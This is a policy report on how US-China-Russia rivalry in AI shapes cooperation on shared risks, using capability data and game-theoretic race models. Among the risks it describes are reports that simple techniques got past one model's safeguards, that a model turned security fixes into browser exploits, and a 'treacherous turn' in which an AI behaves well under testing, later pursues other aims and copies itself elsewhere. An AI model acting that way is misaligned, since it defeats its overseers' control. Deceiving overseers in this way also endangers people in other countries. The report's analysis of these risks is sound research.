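# How competition between the United States, China and Russia affects cooperation on shared AI risks

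## The three states, the risks they share and what cooperation can mean

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). They compete to build the most capable systems, to sell them abroad and to control the chips that run them. Russia also competes but is far behind. Some of AI's dangers would reach well beyond the country that built or used the system, which gives the three governments a reason to work together against them. Researchers have used game theory, surveys, Cold War history and the diplomatic record to study whether competition weakens that reason.

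### Where the three states stand

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Since 2023 American developers have built all of them, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many standard tests into a single index of capability. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average over that period, never by less than four and at one point by fourteen. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, which the American company Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, holds the record on that index.

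The newest measurement, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), puts China closer. It covers models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that anyone can download, run and alter them. For each one, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, China led among open-weight models. The best, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the closed models, while the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The method covers only public releases, so a laboratory with a stronger private model is further ahead than the figures suggest.

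Other testers find a wider gap. The US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) used a statistical model borrowed from school examinations, in which a system *i* with ability θᵢ succeeds at a task *j* of difficulty δⱼ with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the S-shaped logistic curve. DeepSeek V4 came out about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results put its model level with American systems only two months old. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. CAISI included some that no developer could have seen in advance, and DeepSeek did worse on several of them. In July, CAISI (2026) judged another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, similar to an American one six months older.

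Stanford University's AI Index said in April 2026 that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7%, as Business Today (2026) reported. That is hard to reconcile with CAISI's scale, on which the best American model it tested that month had more than ten times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task. But a small percentage lead on one leaderboard can coexist with a long lag in months, because the two measure different things. Three to eight months is a fair summary of the Chinese lag in 2026, though testers work for interested parties often enough that relying on a single number would be unwise.

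The gap in computing power is much wider. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. This is partly due to US export controls, which restrict the sale or rental of advanced chips to Chinese users. According to DW (2026), Chinese firms have responded by producing dozens of open models using "good enough" technology. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models extensively and that much of this use is hard to track.

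Russia does not appear in these comparisons. All countries other than the United States and China share the remaining 18% or so of new computing capacity, and Russia has only a fraction of that. It matters here because it and the United States together hold most of the world's nuclear warheads. A state does not need a frontier model to put AI into a command system, or to misread what someone else's AI has done.

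### Four dangers that cross borders

From here on, a shared risk means a danger from AI that can harm a country other than the one that built or used the system. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks into three groups by cause: people misuse a system on purpose, a system pursues aims its makers did not intend, or harm builds up unintentionally as AI becomes part of society. The dangers that come up most often between Washington and Beijing belong mainly to the first two groups.

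AI-aided cyberattack is the best documented of the shared risks. Software makers often publish a security fix before it reaches users' machines, which gives attackers time to study the fix and work out the flaw it repairs. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports a test of this method using GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released with open weights in August 2026. Working offline and without human help, the model broke six recent versions of the Firefox browser, using about $1,000 of computing for each. The attacker could read files on a user's computer once the user loaded a web page. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome. Even so, anyone with about $1,000 could use a Chinese model to attack an American browser that has 200 million users around the world.

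The American lead in AI gives less protection against cyberattacks than one might expect. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures how long it takes for the abilities of the best closed models to appear in models that anyone can download, and that is not long to repair the world's software. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) found that the delay is shrinking. It was six to ten months for the open models the institute tested in 2025, and four to seven months for GLM-5.2. An attacker also doesn't need the best model. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the Chinese model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. But in one attempt out of ten, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack. The network had no active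 defenders, so the result applies to the many firms that are small and badly protected.

A model's safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests, are separate from its abilities. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. But the British and American institutes, which have no product to sell, similarly found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

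The evidence is thinner for biological misuse, though an outbreak could spread to any country, regardless of whose model helped start it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from early 2025, scored 38.6% on a virology test, against a human average of 22.6%, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of *Red Lines*. Making a working pathogen takes much more than the knowledge needed for a good test score, including materials, equipment and practical skill. But stronger models have followed R1, and no government can recall weights that people have already downloaded. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), written for Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Xiao Qian describes a Chinese fear, much like the American one, that small groups or even individuals could gain abilities that only advanced state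 laboratories used to have.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. In what Grey and Segerie call a treacherous turn, a system behaves well while its developers train and test it, then shows other priorities once it is in use and capable enough to act on them. If it can write good code, it may be able to write code that copies it to other machines, in any country. This scenario is hypothetical, but Grey and Segerie say that current systems already show early examples of misaligned behaviour. Both American and Chinese companies were poorly prepared when they wrote. In the summer of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, graded seven companies on their plans for extreme risks. None got better than a D, and five, including the Chinese firms Zhipu and DeepSeek, got an F.

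Military escalation can begin with an error, without malice or highly capable AI. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false. That fault did not involve AI, but Xiao argues that as AI systems grow more autonomous and harder to inspect, a government may be unable to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack and may assume the worst. If an AI agent escaped its controls in one country and broke into a power company's network in another, the people defending that network would see something very much like an act of the first country's government. The other dangers can therefore contribute to military escalation, a risk for which Russia matters as much as China.

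### Five levels of cooperation

Cooperation on AI safety can take many forms, from a conference to a treaty. These forms can be ranked by how much each requires of a government that distrusts the other side.

Level 1 is talking. Officials or experts meet and describe their worries, and neither side owes the other anything afterwards.

Level 2 is notifying, in which each side tells the other when an AI system has caused or is about to cause harm that could cross the border.

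Level 3 means sharing how to test a model for dangerous abilities, what the tests found, and which safeguards worked and which failed.

Level 4 is verifying commitments. Each side lets the other check that it is keeping a promise, such as testing models before release.

Level 5 is agreeing to restraint. Both sides give up something they could have built or used that might have given them an advantage.

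The United States and China have cooperated unofficially at level 1 for years. Xiao describes meetings of scientists and policy experts that continued quietly while official relations worsened. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks, the AI Dialogue, and to open a line for notices about AI incidents. Using that line would be level 2 cooperation.

The joint test of Kimi K3 is an example of level 3 cooperation between allies. Two government institutes ran it together and published one set of findings. CAISI has no comparable arrangement with a Chinese institute. It tested DeepSeek V4 on cloud machines it chose itself, which anyone can do without permission because the weights are open. People in China can read the result, and it may help them, but nobody there agreed to an exchange. Under this scale, publishing weights does not count as cooperation either, because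 it also involves no agreed exchange. It shares capability but not necessarily safety information, meaning knowledge that helps others prevent harm, such as incident reports, test methods and safeguards.

Verification comes before restraint on this scale because states can make and check smaller promises first, and because a rival that gives up an advantage without any means of checking is relying on trust it does not have. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, expect verification to work mainly by tracking the use of computing power. As a precedent, they cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tried out methods for checking limits on nuclear tests. Governments can skip levels, and agreement at a low level does not guarantee agreement at a higher one.

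### The claim and its rivals

This report tests the claim that competition over AI makes the three states less willing to share safety information and to coordinate. The mechanism is competitive pressure, meaning the incentive to move faster or reveal less because a rival may gain from one's caution or openness. Grey and Segerie list races and failures to coordinate among the factors that worsen every other AI risk. Xiao argues that where governments read every advance as one side's loss, safety cooperation becomes difficult "precisely when it is most necessary". If the claim is right, sharper competition should push governments down the scale for a given level of danger.

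The opposing view is that shared danger can bring competitors together. Brundage and Werner point out that the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control agreements and set up hotlines during the decades when they competed for nuclear dominance. They argue that export controls only delay China's development of very powerful AI systems, so the United States cannot plan on being the only country with dangerous models and will need some say in how others handle theirs. A narrow gap between the two countries' AI capabilities gives each side more reason to hurry, but it also makes the other side's carelessness more of a threat. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that both governments were voicing concern about AI's risks in September 2026. Voicing concern takes little effort, however, so the test is whether cooperation increases after a scare even while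 the competition continues.

Domestic politics may explain much of what people blame on rivalry. Xiao suspects that treating China purely as a rival appeals to Washington partly because it produces agreement at home. Brundage and Werner base much of their optimism on one administration, which they saw as fond of deals and less attached to the liberal international order that Beijing resents. On either view, cooperation should change with who governs and what their supporters want, even when the competition has not changed. Cooperation with allies is a useful check on this, because a government that cuts back its safety work for its own reasons will have less to share with Britain as well as with China, and competition with China would poorly explain why it shares less with Britain.

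The last rival explanation is that the distrust is older than AI. The House Homeland Security Committee opened its case against Chinese models by recalling Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese makers of telephone network equipment. In 2012, ten years before ChatGPT, the House intelligence committee called their products a threat to American networks. If old distrust explains the refusals to cooperate, the same refusals should appear in fields where AI gives nobody an edge, and a pause in the AI race would do little to end them. Old distrust and AI competition are hard to separate in practice because politicians use the old quarrel to explain the new one, as the Homeland Security Committee's chairmen do when they treat cheap Chinese models as a repeat of Huawei.

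## Models of why rivals cut safety to stay ahead

Researchers have built several mathematical models of races in which each side can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. In a model, they can make two rivals more hostile to each other, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the rivals become less careful, which nobody can do with real governments. Researchers can use these models to work out what rivals would do if they faced those incentives, but they need other evidence to show whether the United States, China and Russia do face them.

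### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's *s* is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the resulting disaster harms every team equally.

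A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is enmity, or how much worse a team finds a rival's safe victory than its own. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*₁, the trailing team can win only by setting its own safety below *s*₁ − Δ. By going just below that level it wins, with an expected payoff of almost exactly *s*₁ − Δ. If it accepts defeat instead, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*₁, because the leader's AI works with probability *s*₁ and is then worth 1 − *e* to the loser. So it undercuts the leader when

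*s*₁ − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*₁,

which simplifies to *s*₁ > Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. This matches the result that Armstrong and colleagues give.

If the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.25, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.2/0.25 = 0.8, which leaves a 20% risk of disaster. The risk rises to 60% when enmity is 0.5 and 80% when it is 1. The technology and the teams' abilities are the same in all three cases.

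With the same payoffs, if both teams promised complete safety and kept their promise, the leader would still win, its AI would be certain to work, and the trailing team would get 1 − *e*. But the trailing team could break its promise, cut its safety to just under 0.8 and win.

| Enmity | Leader's safety in the race | Disaster risk in the race | Trailing team's payoff: race | Trailing team's payoff: agreement | Trailing team's payoff: cheating |
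|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

As enmity rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the trailing team's gain from an agreement doubles from 0.15 to 0.30, which fits the view that danger can bring competitors together. But the team's gain from cheating rises faster, from 0.05 to 0.30, so the leader has a greater need for a way to check compliance. At an enmity of 1, the trailing team gets nothing whether or not it signs, so its only reason to sign is to cheat.

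Armstrong and colleagues also average the risk over different leads by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A higher μ makes skill and resources count for more in the race and skipping precautions count for less, which always lowers the risk. With μ at 1, their formula gives two teams an average disaster risk of 42% at an enmity of 0.5 and 67% at an enmity of 1. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the risk is 83%, because the best two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than two teams alone. These figures are for teams that know each other's capabilities.

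In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) use the same model to study one way of reducing enmity, in which all competitors promise in advance that the winner will give away part of its profits. If the winner gives half to causes that every competitor values as highly as its own victory, effective enmity halves. In the example above, this would reduce enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 and the disaster risk from 60% to 20%. Bova and colleagues focus on companies, and worry that a company with such powerful AI could disrupt any legal proceedings to make it pay. It would be even harder to hold a state to its promise.

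### When a state that is behind takes the gamble

In Armstrong's two-team race, the trailing team never wins and matters only because the leader cuts safety to stay ahead of it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper, models a race between states in which the trailing state has a real chance of winning. Both states also have a reason to wait, because each learns over time how to use the technology safely.

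Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3, and in every period it has some chance of moving up. At level 3 it can deploy the technology without risk. Before that, it can wait or deploy early. Deploying the most powerful version it knows how to build gives it the best chance of winning but also the highest chance of causing a disaster. A version one level down is weaker but safer. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, while losing lowers a state's payoff by *e*, which is always less than 1.

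A simplified case shows when the laggard gambles. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits, which costs it *e*. If it deploys now, it causes a disaster with probability *d*. With probability *f* the attempt comes to nothing and it loses anyway, and otherwise it wins. Its expected cost is then *d* + *fe*, so it deploys when

*e*(1 − *f*) > *d*.

The left side is enmity multiplied by the chance that the attempt settles the race. If that chance is one half, a state with an enmity of 0.3 will accept a disaster risk of up to 15%, and one with an enmity of 0.6 will accept up to 30%. The full model adds the laggard's chance of catching up and the leader's response, but the laggard's choice still depends on the same two things. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard cuts corners when the rivals are highly adversarial and it is not too far behind. If either condition fails, it does not cut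 corners unless it catches up. Stafford and colleagues suggest that Britain would be unlikely to take such a risk to beat the United States to a new weapon, but that Russia might.

The two models therefore give different results for close races. In Armstrong's model of two teams, a smaller gap always means more danger, but in the model of two states, the effect depends on enmity. If enmity is moderate, the laggard waits, and the danger rises once it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is capable, the danger falls when it catches up, because it can then deploy something just as powerful that it understands better.

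China, three to eight months behind, looks like a capable laggard. Russia is so far behind in frontier AI that it has little to gain from taking risks with it, though it may take risks elsewhere. Stafford and colleagues suggest its tactical nuclear weapons as a possible example of how a state acts when it fears falling behind. If enmity between Washington and Beijing is high, a policy that keeps China slightly behind but still able to compete could leave it in the most dangerous position. Stafford and colleagues are wary of drawing advice about the gap from their model, though, and think reducing enmity may be more effective. In their results, more enmity never makes a race safer.

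Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can make a disaster more likely. In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both states avoid the most powerful version they can build if each attempt carries a disaster risk above about 20%. Below about 17%, both use it at every stage. Cutting the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall chance of a disaster. This gives a state a reason to withhold safety findings from a rival even when it has no lead to protect, and Stafford and colleagues advise scientists to consider sometimes waiting until a safeguard is much better before they share it. The argument weakens as enmity rises, because a very hostile rival may already be using its riskiest systems, and making those safer helps everyone.

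Where the model allows several outcomes that rational states could settle on, Stafford and colleagues pick the one with the lowest risk, so a real race could go worse than these results suggest.

### How much of the hurry comes from rivalry

A developer may neglect a shared risk because it is competing with a rival, or simply because it ignores harm that would fall on others. Gan (2026) tries to measure these two causes separately in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers three AI companies in one country, from the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three, but only one company wins a commercial prize,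 and arriving earlier improves its odds of winning.

Gan asks how much danger a month's delay must remove before a company will accept it. If one rule bound all three companies, the answer would be *r*, the rate at which they discount the future, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. For a company in a race the answer is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of companies and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. κ measures decisiveness, meaning how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. With three companies, π at 0.5 and κ at 7.5% a month, this comes to about 8.3%, or 33 times as much as under the common rule. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points of it, ignoring the danger to the other companies for 0.5, and the contest for the prize for 7.5.

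In the race, the companies get through the period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. This gap in risk has two causes, the contest and the harm the companies ignore, and the share due to each depends on which is removed first. Removing only the contest lowers the risk to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If the companies first start counting all the harm they might do, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest after that closes only 39% of the original gap. Because the two causes multiply each other, neither figure is the right one, and their average is 65%. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, the contest's average share drops to 44% and ignored harm becomes the larger cause.

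The exact shares deserve little weight because Gan's inputs are illustrative rather than measured. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set κ so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research, which made the contest account for whatever the other causes could not. The distinction between the causes is still useful for thinking about governments, though Gan does not model them here. Lowering the stakes of losing should help a great deal if rivalry is the main cause of haste. But if each country mostly ignores the harm it could do abroad, friendlier relations would leave much of the problem in place.

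Decisiveness strongly affects risk in both settings. Halving κ, which measures decisiveness, lowers the risk of catastrophe in Gan's race from 75% to 49%, and doubling it raises the risk to 81%. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) likewise finds that more decisive races between states are usually more dangerous.

One company slowing down reduces the risk much less than a rule that slows them all. If a single company slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research only from 50% to 35% of computing power, and the risk falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as under the common rule. Extra safety work also loses some of its effect because the companies respond by racing faster. When Gan raises the share of computing power every company gives to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk falls only to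 54%. Gan expects no slowdown from the Accord, the voluntary safety agreement that leading US AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026, because it leaves each company free to set its own pace.

### Whether a lead can buy time for safety

Some people see the danger of a close race as a reason for the United States to try harder to win. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays on AI were reportedly influential in Washington, wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that a country far enough ahead could "cash in" part of its lead by pausing to do extra work on alignment, which means making AI systems act as their designers intend. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the "room to maneuver" passage to dispute it. Supporters of racing add that safety researchers need the most capable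 models, both to study and to help with the research. If so, slowing AI down would also slow safety research.

Armstrong's formula partly supports this argument. The leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity (Δ/*e*), so doubling the lead doubles safety until it is complete. But if a country doubles its lead from 0.2 to 0.4 by racing, and this raises enmity from 0.5 to 1, its safety stays at 0.4. The model also takes the lead as given, whereas a country racing to gain one may skip precautions along the way.

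Gan's figures give a rough idea of how much a lead could reduce the risk of catastrophe. If all three companies cut research from 50% to 25% of their computing power, they would finish about four months later and the risk would fall from 75% to 66%. A twelve-month delay could lower it to 47%. Most estimates of the American lead over China are closer to four months than to twelve. So if Gan's assumptions are roughly right, using the whole lead to slow down would reduce the risk somewhat but leave most of it in place.

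*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) is the fullest reply to the case for racing. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. The paper argues that racing uses up the time it is supposed to gain. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have only half as long with each generation of models. It adds that testing a model for dangerous abilities is of little use unless the developer can stop when the results are bad, and a race makes stopping harder. Better models also can't speed up protections that depend on politics, such as new laws or an agreement to prevent war over AI.

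Aschenbrenner could answer that the pause comes later, once the lead is secure. Whether that works depends on the leader keeping its lead and then choosing to use it for safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the leader could keep its lead, because spies can steal a model's weights, competitors can train their own models on its outputs, and a country that expects to lose may sabotage or bomb data centres. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the leader would use its lead for safety. The plan needs a government that cares about alignment, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration. This second doubt seems more serious, because even a large lead won't improve safety if nobody intends to use it for that.

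Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also describe the dispute using payoffs, where only their order is meant to matter. In the view of those who support racing, two countries get 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country then does better by racing whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Critics of racing lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 because of the added danger, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because a lead is hard to turn into dominance.

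Even after both changes, a country never does worse by racing than by holding back. This changes only when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, to reflect what cooperation and perhaps deterrence could achieve. The game is then a stag hunt, in which each country does best to hold back if it expects the other to do so, and to race otherwise. Their conclusion therefore depends on cooperation being workable, which the payoffs alone can't establish. If it is, each country's expectations of the other matter a great deal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that China was not clearly racing when they wrote, and that an American decision to race could persuade it to start.

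### What the results depend on

All of these models assume a safety-performance trade-off, in which effort or time spent on safety slows a developer down. Armstrong's model uses the simplest version, where each unit of safety lowers the developer's score by one unit. If each unit of safety instead lowers the score by only *k* units, the same derivation gives the leader a safety level of Δ/(*ke*), so halving *k* raises safety as much as doubling the lead or halving enmity. If safety doesn't lower the score at all, the leader chooses complete safety regardless of enmity.

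Trade-offs between safety and staying ahead certainly exist. Stafford and colleagues recount that President Eisenhower gave American commanders in Europe the authority to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion, although he knew that this raised the risk of an unintended nuclear war. In an AI company, safety research and capability research compete for the same chips. But some safety work barely slows a developer down or even helps it compete, since customers and generals both want systems that follow instructions, and rivalry gives nobody a reason to skip that work. The models use an assumed value for the trade-off, not a measured one, and the real value probably varies considerably between precautions.

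The models also assume that decision-makers fear a disaster at least as much as defeat. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, and Stafford and colleagues keep it below 1. Rendall and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which treated losing to the other side as worse than death. Officials who thought that way about AI would take greater risks than either model predicts. Others might be more cautious than the models suggest. A later section describes a laboratory race game that tests how people behave when facing a similar choice.

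Treating a state as one actor may be the most misleading simplification. The US companies building frontier AI compete with each other as well as with China. In Armstrong's model, how careful the leading team can be depends on its lead over the second team, whatever their nationality. If both are American, the leading company can't use the country's lead over China to be more careful, because it would lose to its American rival first. The country could use its lead this way only if something held all of its companies to the same pace.

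Governments are not always consistent either. Washington has declared that it intends to win the race, but Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China. They also cite research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that the claim that China is racing to superintelligence came almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States, and that technology companies did much of the lobbying. If he is right, enmity is not the constant that the models assume, and some of those who influence it have a commercial interest in keeping it high.

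## Models of when rivals share information or hold back

Rivals in a race can share two kinds of information. Capability information is about how far each has got, including how strong its best model is, how much computing power it has and how soon it expects the next advance. Safety information is knowledge that helps others prevent harm. A score showing that a model can break into computer networks is capability information, while the test method and a safeguard against such attacks are safety information. Some reports contain both. For example, a notice that an AI agent has escaped from a test environment warns other developers but also reveals what the agent can do.

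States have different reasons for withholding information about AI capabilities and for withholding safeguards. Information about capabilities changes how hard a rival races, while a safeguard changes how dangerous the rival's systems are and possibly how willing the rival is to use them.

### Showing a rival where it stands

Emery-Xu and colleagues study whether a race becomes safer when two states know each other's capabilities. They start from Armstrong's race model but change how the winner is decided. Instead of a certain win for the state with the higher performance *k*, its capability minus its safety, state *i* beats state *j* with probability

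exp(*mk*ᵢ) / [exp(*mk*ᵢ) + exp(*mk*ⱼ)],

where *m* is decisiveness. When *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss. When it is 6, a state that leads by 0.2 wins 77% of the time. As *m* grows without limit, the race turns into Armstrong's.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of the same paper, gives formulas for the leader's safety in a fully decisive race. If capabilities are public, the leader's safety is again its lead divided by enmity. If they are secret, it is the leader's own capability divided by one plus enmity. Neither value can exceed 1. In a made-up race with an enmity of 0.5 and a leader whose capability is 0.9, the leader's safety is therefore 0.6 if capabilities are secret and twice its lead, up to 1, if they are public.

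| Illustration | Leader's capability | Laggard's capability | Disaster risk if secret | Disaster risk if public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far apart | 0.9 | 0.3 | 40% | 0% |
| Close | 0.9 | 0.8 | 40% | 80% |

Under secrecy, the leader can't tell whether the laggard is close or far behind, so it picks the same safety level in both cases, 0.9/1.5 = 0.6. Under openness, it chooses more safety when the laggard is far behind and less when the laggard is close. With these numbers, openness is safer whenever the laggard has less than two thirds of the leader's capability.

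Even in a fully decisive race, openness can be less risky on average than secrecy, depending on how often rivals are close in capability. Over all pairs of capabilities between 0 and 1, the same formulas give an average risk of 42% with openness and 56% with secrecy. If capabilities range from 0 to 2 instead, both risks fall, but openness becomes the riskier choice, at 23% compared with 19% for secrecy. This is because a wider range reduces the chance that a weak state wins, the main danger in a secret race, faster than it reduces the chance of a close race, the main danger in an open one.

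The case for openness is clearer in less decisive races. When luck plays a larger part, a state gains less by cutting corners, and a state that knows the gap is wide has almost no reason to do so. A state that does not know the size of the gap always has to allow for a close race. In a simulation with enmity set to 0.9, Emery and colleagues found that openness raised the risk only when decisiveness was above about 6. The published paper likewise concludes that openness is less risky except when decisiveness is high.

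The situation is safer still when neither state knows even its own capability, because neither can tell whether cutting corners would benefit it. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a limiting case, since real developers know something about their own progress. In practice the choice is between openness and secrecy, and secrecy has a drawback that they illustrate with the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

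It is uncertain how decisive the AI race is. According to the 2022 draft, decisiveness is probably high if progress comes from running known methods on more computing power, and low if it depends on new ideas. Chinese developers have stayed close behind the Americans with far less computing power, which suggests that resources alone do not decide the race. This supports the case for openness, but that case would weaken if developers came to expect a sudden jump in ability at a known scale.

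Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's systems, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. This makes the race more dangerous because each competitor gets only part of the benefit of its own care, much as each country gets only part of the benefit of cutting its carbon emissions and so does too little. This version seems closer to AI, where many developers run powerful models at once. In a plain-language summary of the paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager suggest that in this case policymakers should pay more attention to the most capable developers, for example by sharing safety knowledge with them. They also warn against relying too heavily on any single model, including theirs.

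The states in the model do not choose what to reveal. This matters for diplomacy because the results show when openness would lower the shared risk, but not when a government would want it. In the two illustrations, both states do better under whichever arrangement is safer, but they can't know which one that is without learning the gap between their capabilities. And if a state shows its capabilities only when it is far ahead, the other can infer from its silence that it isn't far ahead.

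### Trading knowledge for restraint

Information about capabilities may calm a rival, but the rival cannot put it to use. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain over useful knowledge. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building bombs.

Two states play a game with an unlimited number of periods. In each period, a state can pay to do research, which may produce a discovery or cause an accident that hurts both states, or do both. Ordinary discoveries bring a steady income, which is larger when the rival lacks them. One discovery will be transformative, but nobody knows in advance which one. The first state to reach it gains in every later period, and the other loses. At the end of each period, the state that knows more can share some of its knowledge with the other.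 The receiver runs no risk of accidents from this knowledge, because the state that shared it has already made the mistakes.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the transformative discovery for itself. If either side breaks the pact, both race from then on.

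The pact can be self-enforcing because both sides lose something by breaking it. The laggard would lose a free supply of tested technology and have to pay for its own research. The leader would bring the laggard back into the race, and with it the risk that the laggard causes an accident or wins. The laggard's threat to rejoin the race doesn't fade over time, because the shared technology keeps it close enough to compete.

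If the leader instead paid the laggard cash to stay out of the race, the gap would grow until the laggard was no longer a threat, and the leader would stop paying. Expecting this, the laggard would start racing before the gap got that wide, and the leader, expecting that, would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at every earlier stage, so neither side would sign a deal in the first place. Stafford and Trager find that cash deals fail in this way when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the transformative one is a long way off. Cash deals work under other conditions, including some where sharing does not.

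The pact also depends on how far the laggard is behind. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, research has a 40% chance of success in each period, each discovery has a 10% chance of being the transformative one, and losing the race lowers a competitor's payoff four times as much per period as doing research does. If the laggard is one discovery behind, it prefers to race. If it is three or more behind, the leader prefers to keep its knowledge, because it will probably win anyway. The pact suits both only when the gap is two discoveries. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

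It arises when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that the laggard would do research however far behind it was. If they are worth less, a large enough gap always prevents a race, either because the laggard gives up or because the leader shares to avoid the laggard's accidents. If they are worth too much, no gap prevents one. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from four to one in the same example, the leader refuses to share at any gap, because it no longer fears a race enough. Fear of losing, which makes a race more dangerous in the models of the previous section, can also make a bargain possible.

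Rivals can cooperate even when one can't see everything the other does. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret, though it can't openly use what it finds, and an accident would expose it. The laggard gains from cheating under some conditions, but not if accidents are likely or very damaging, or if the transformative discovery is probably far away. In another version, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands over one piece of knowledge at fixed intervals. This can also work, but a run of bad luck may leave the leader with nothing new to give, and the laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating.

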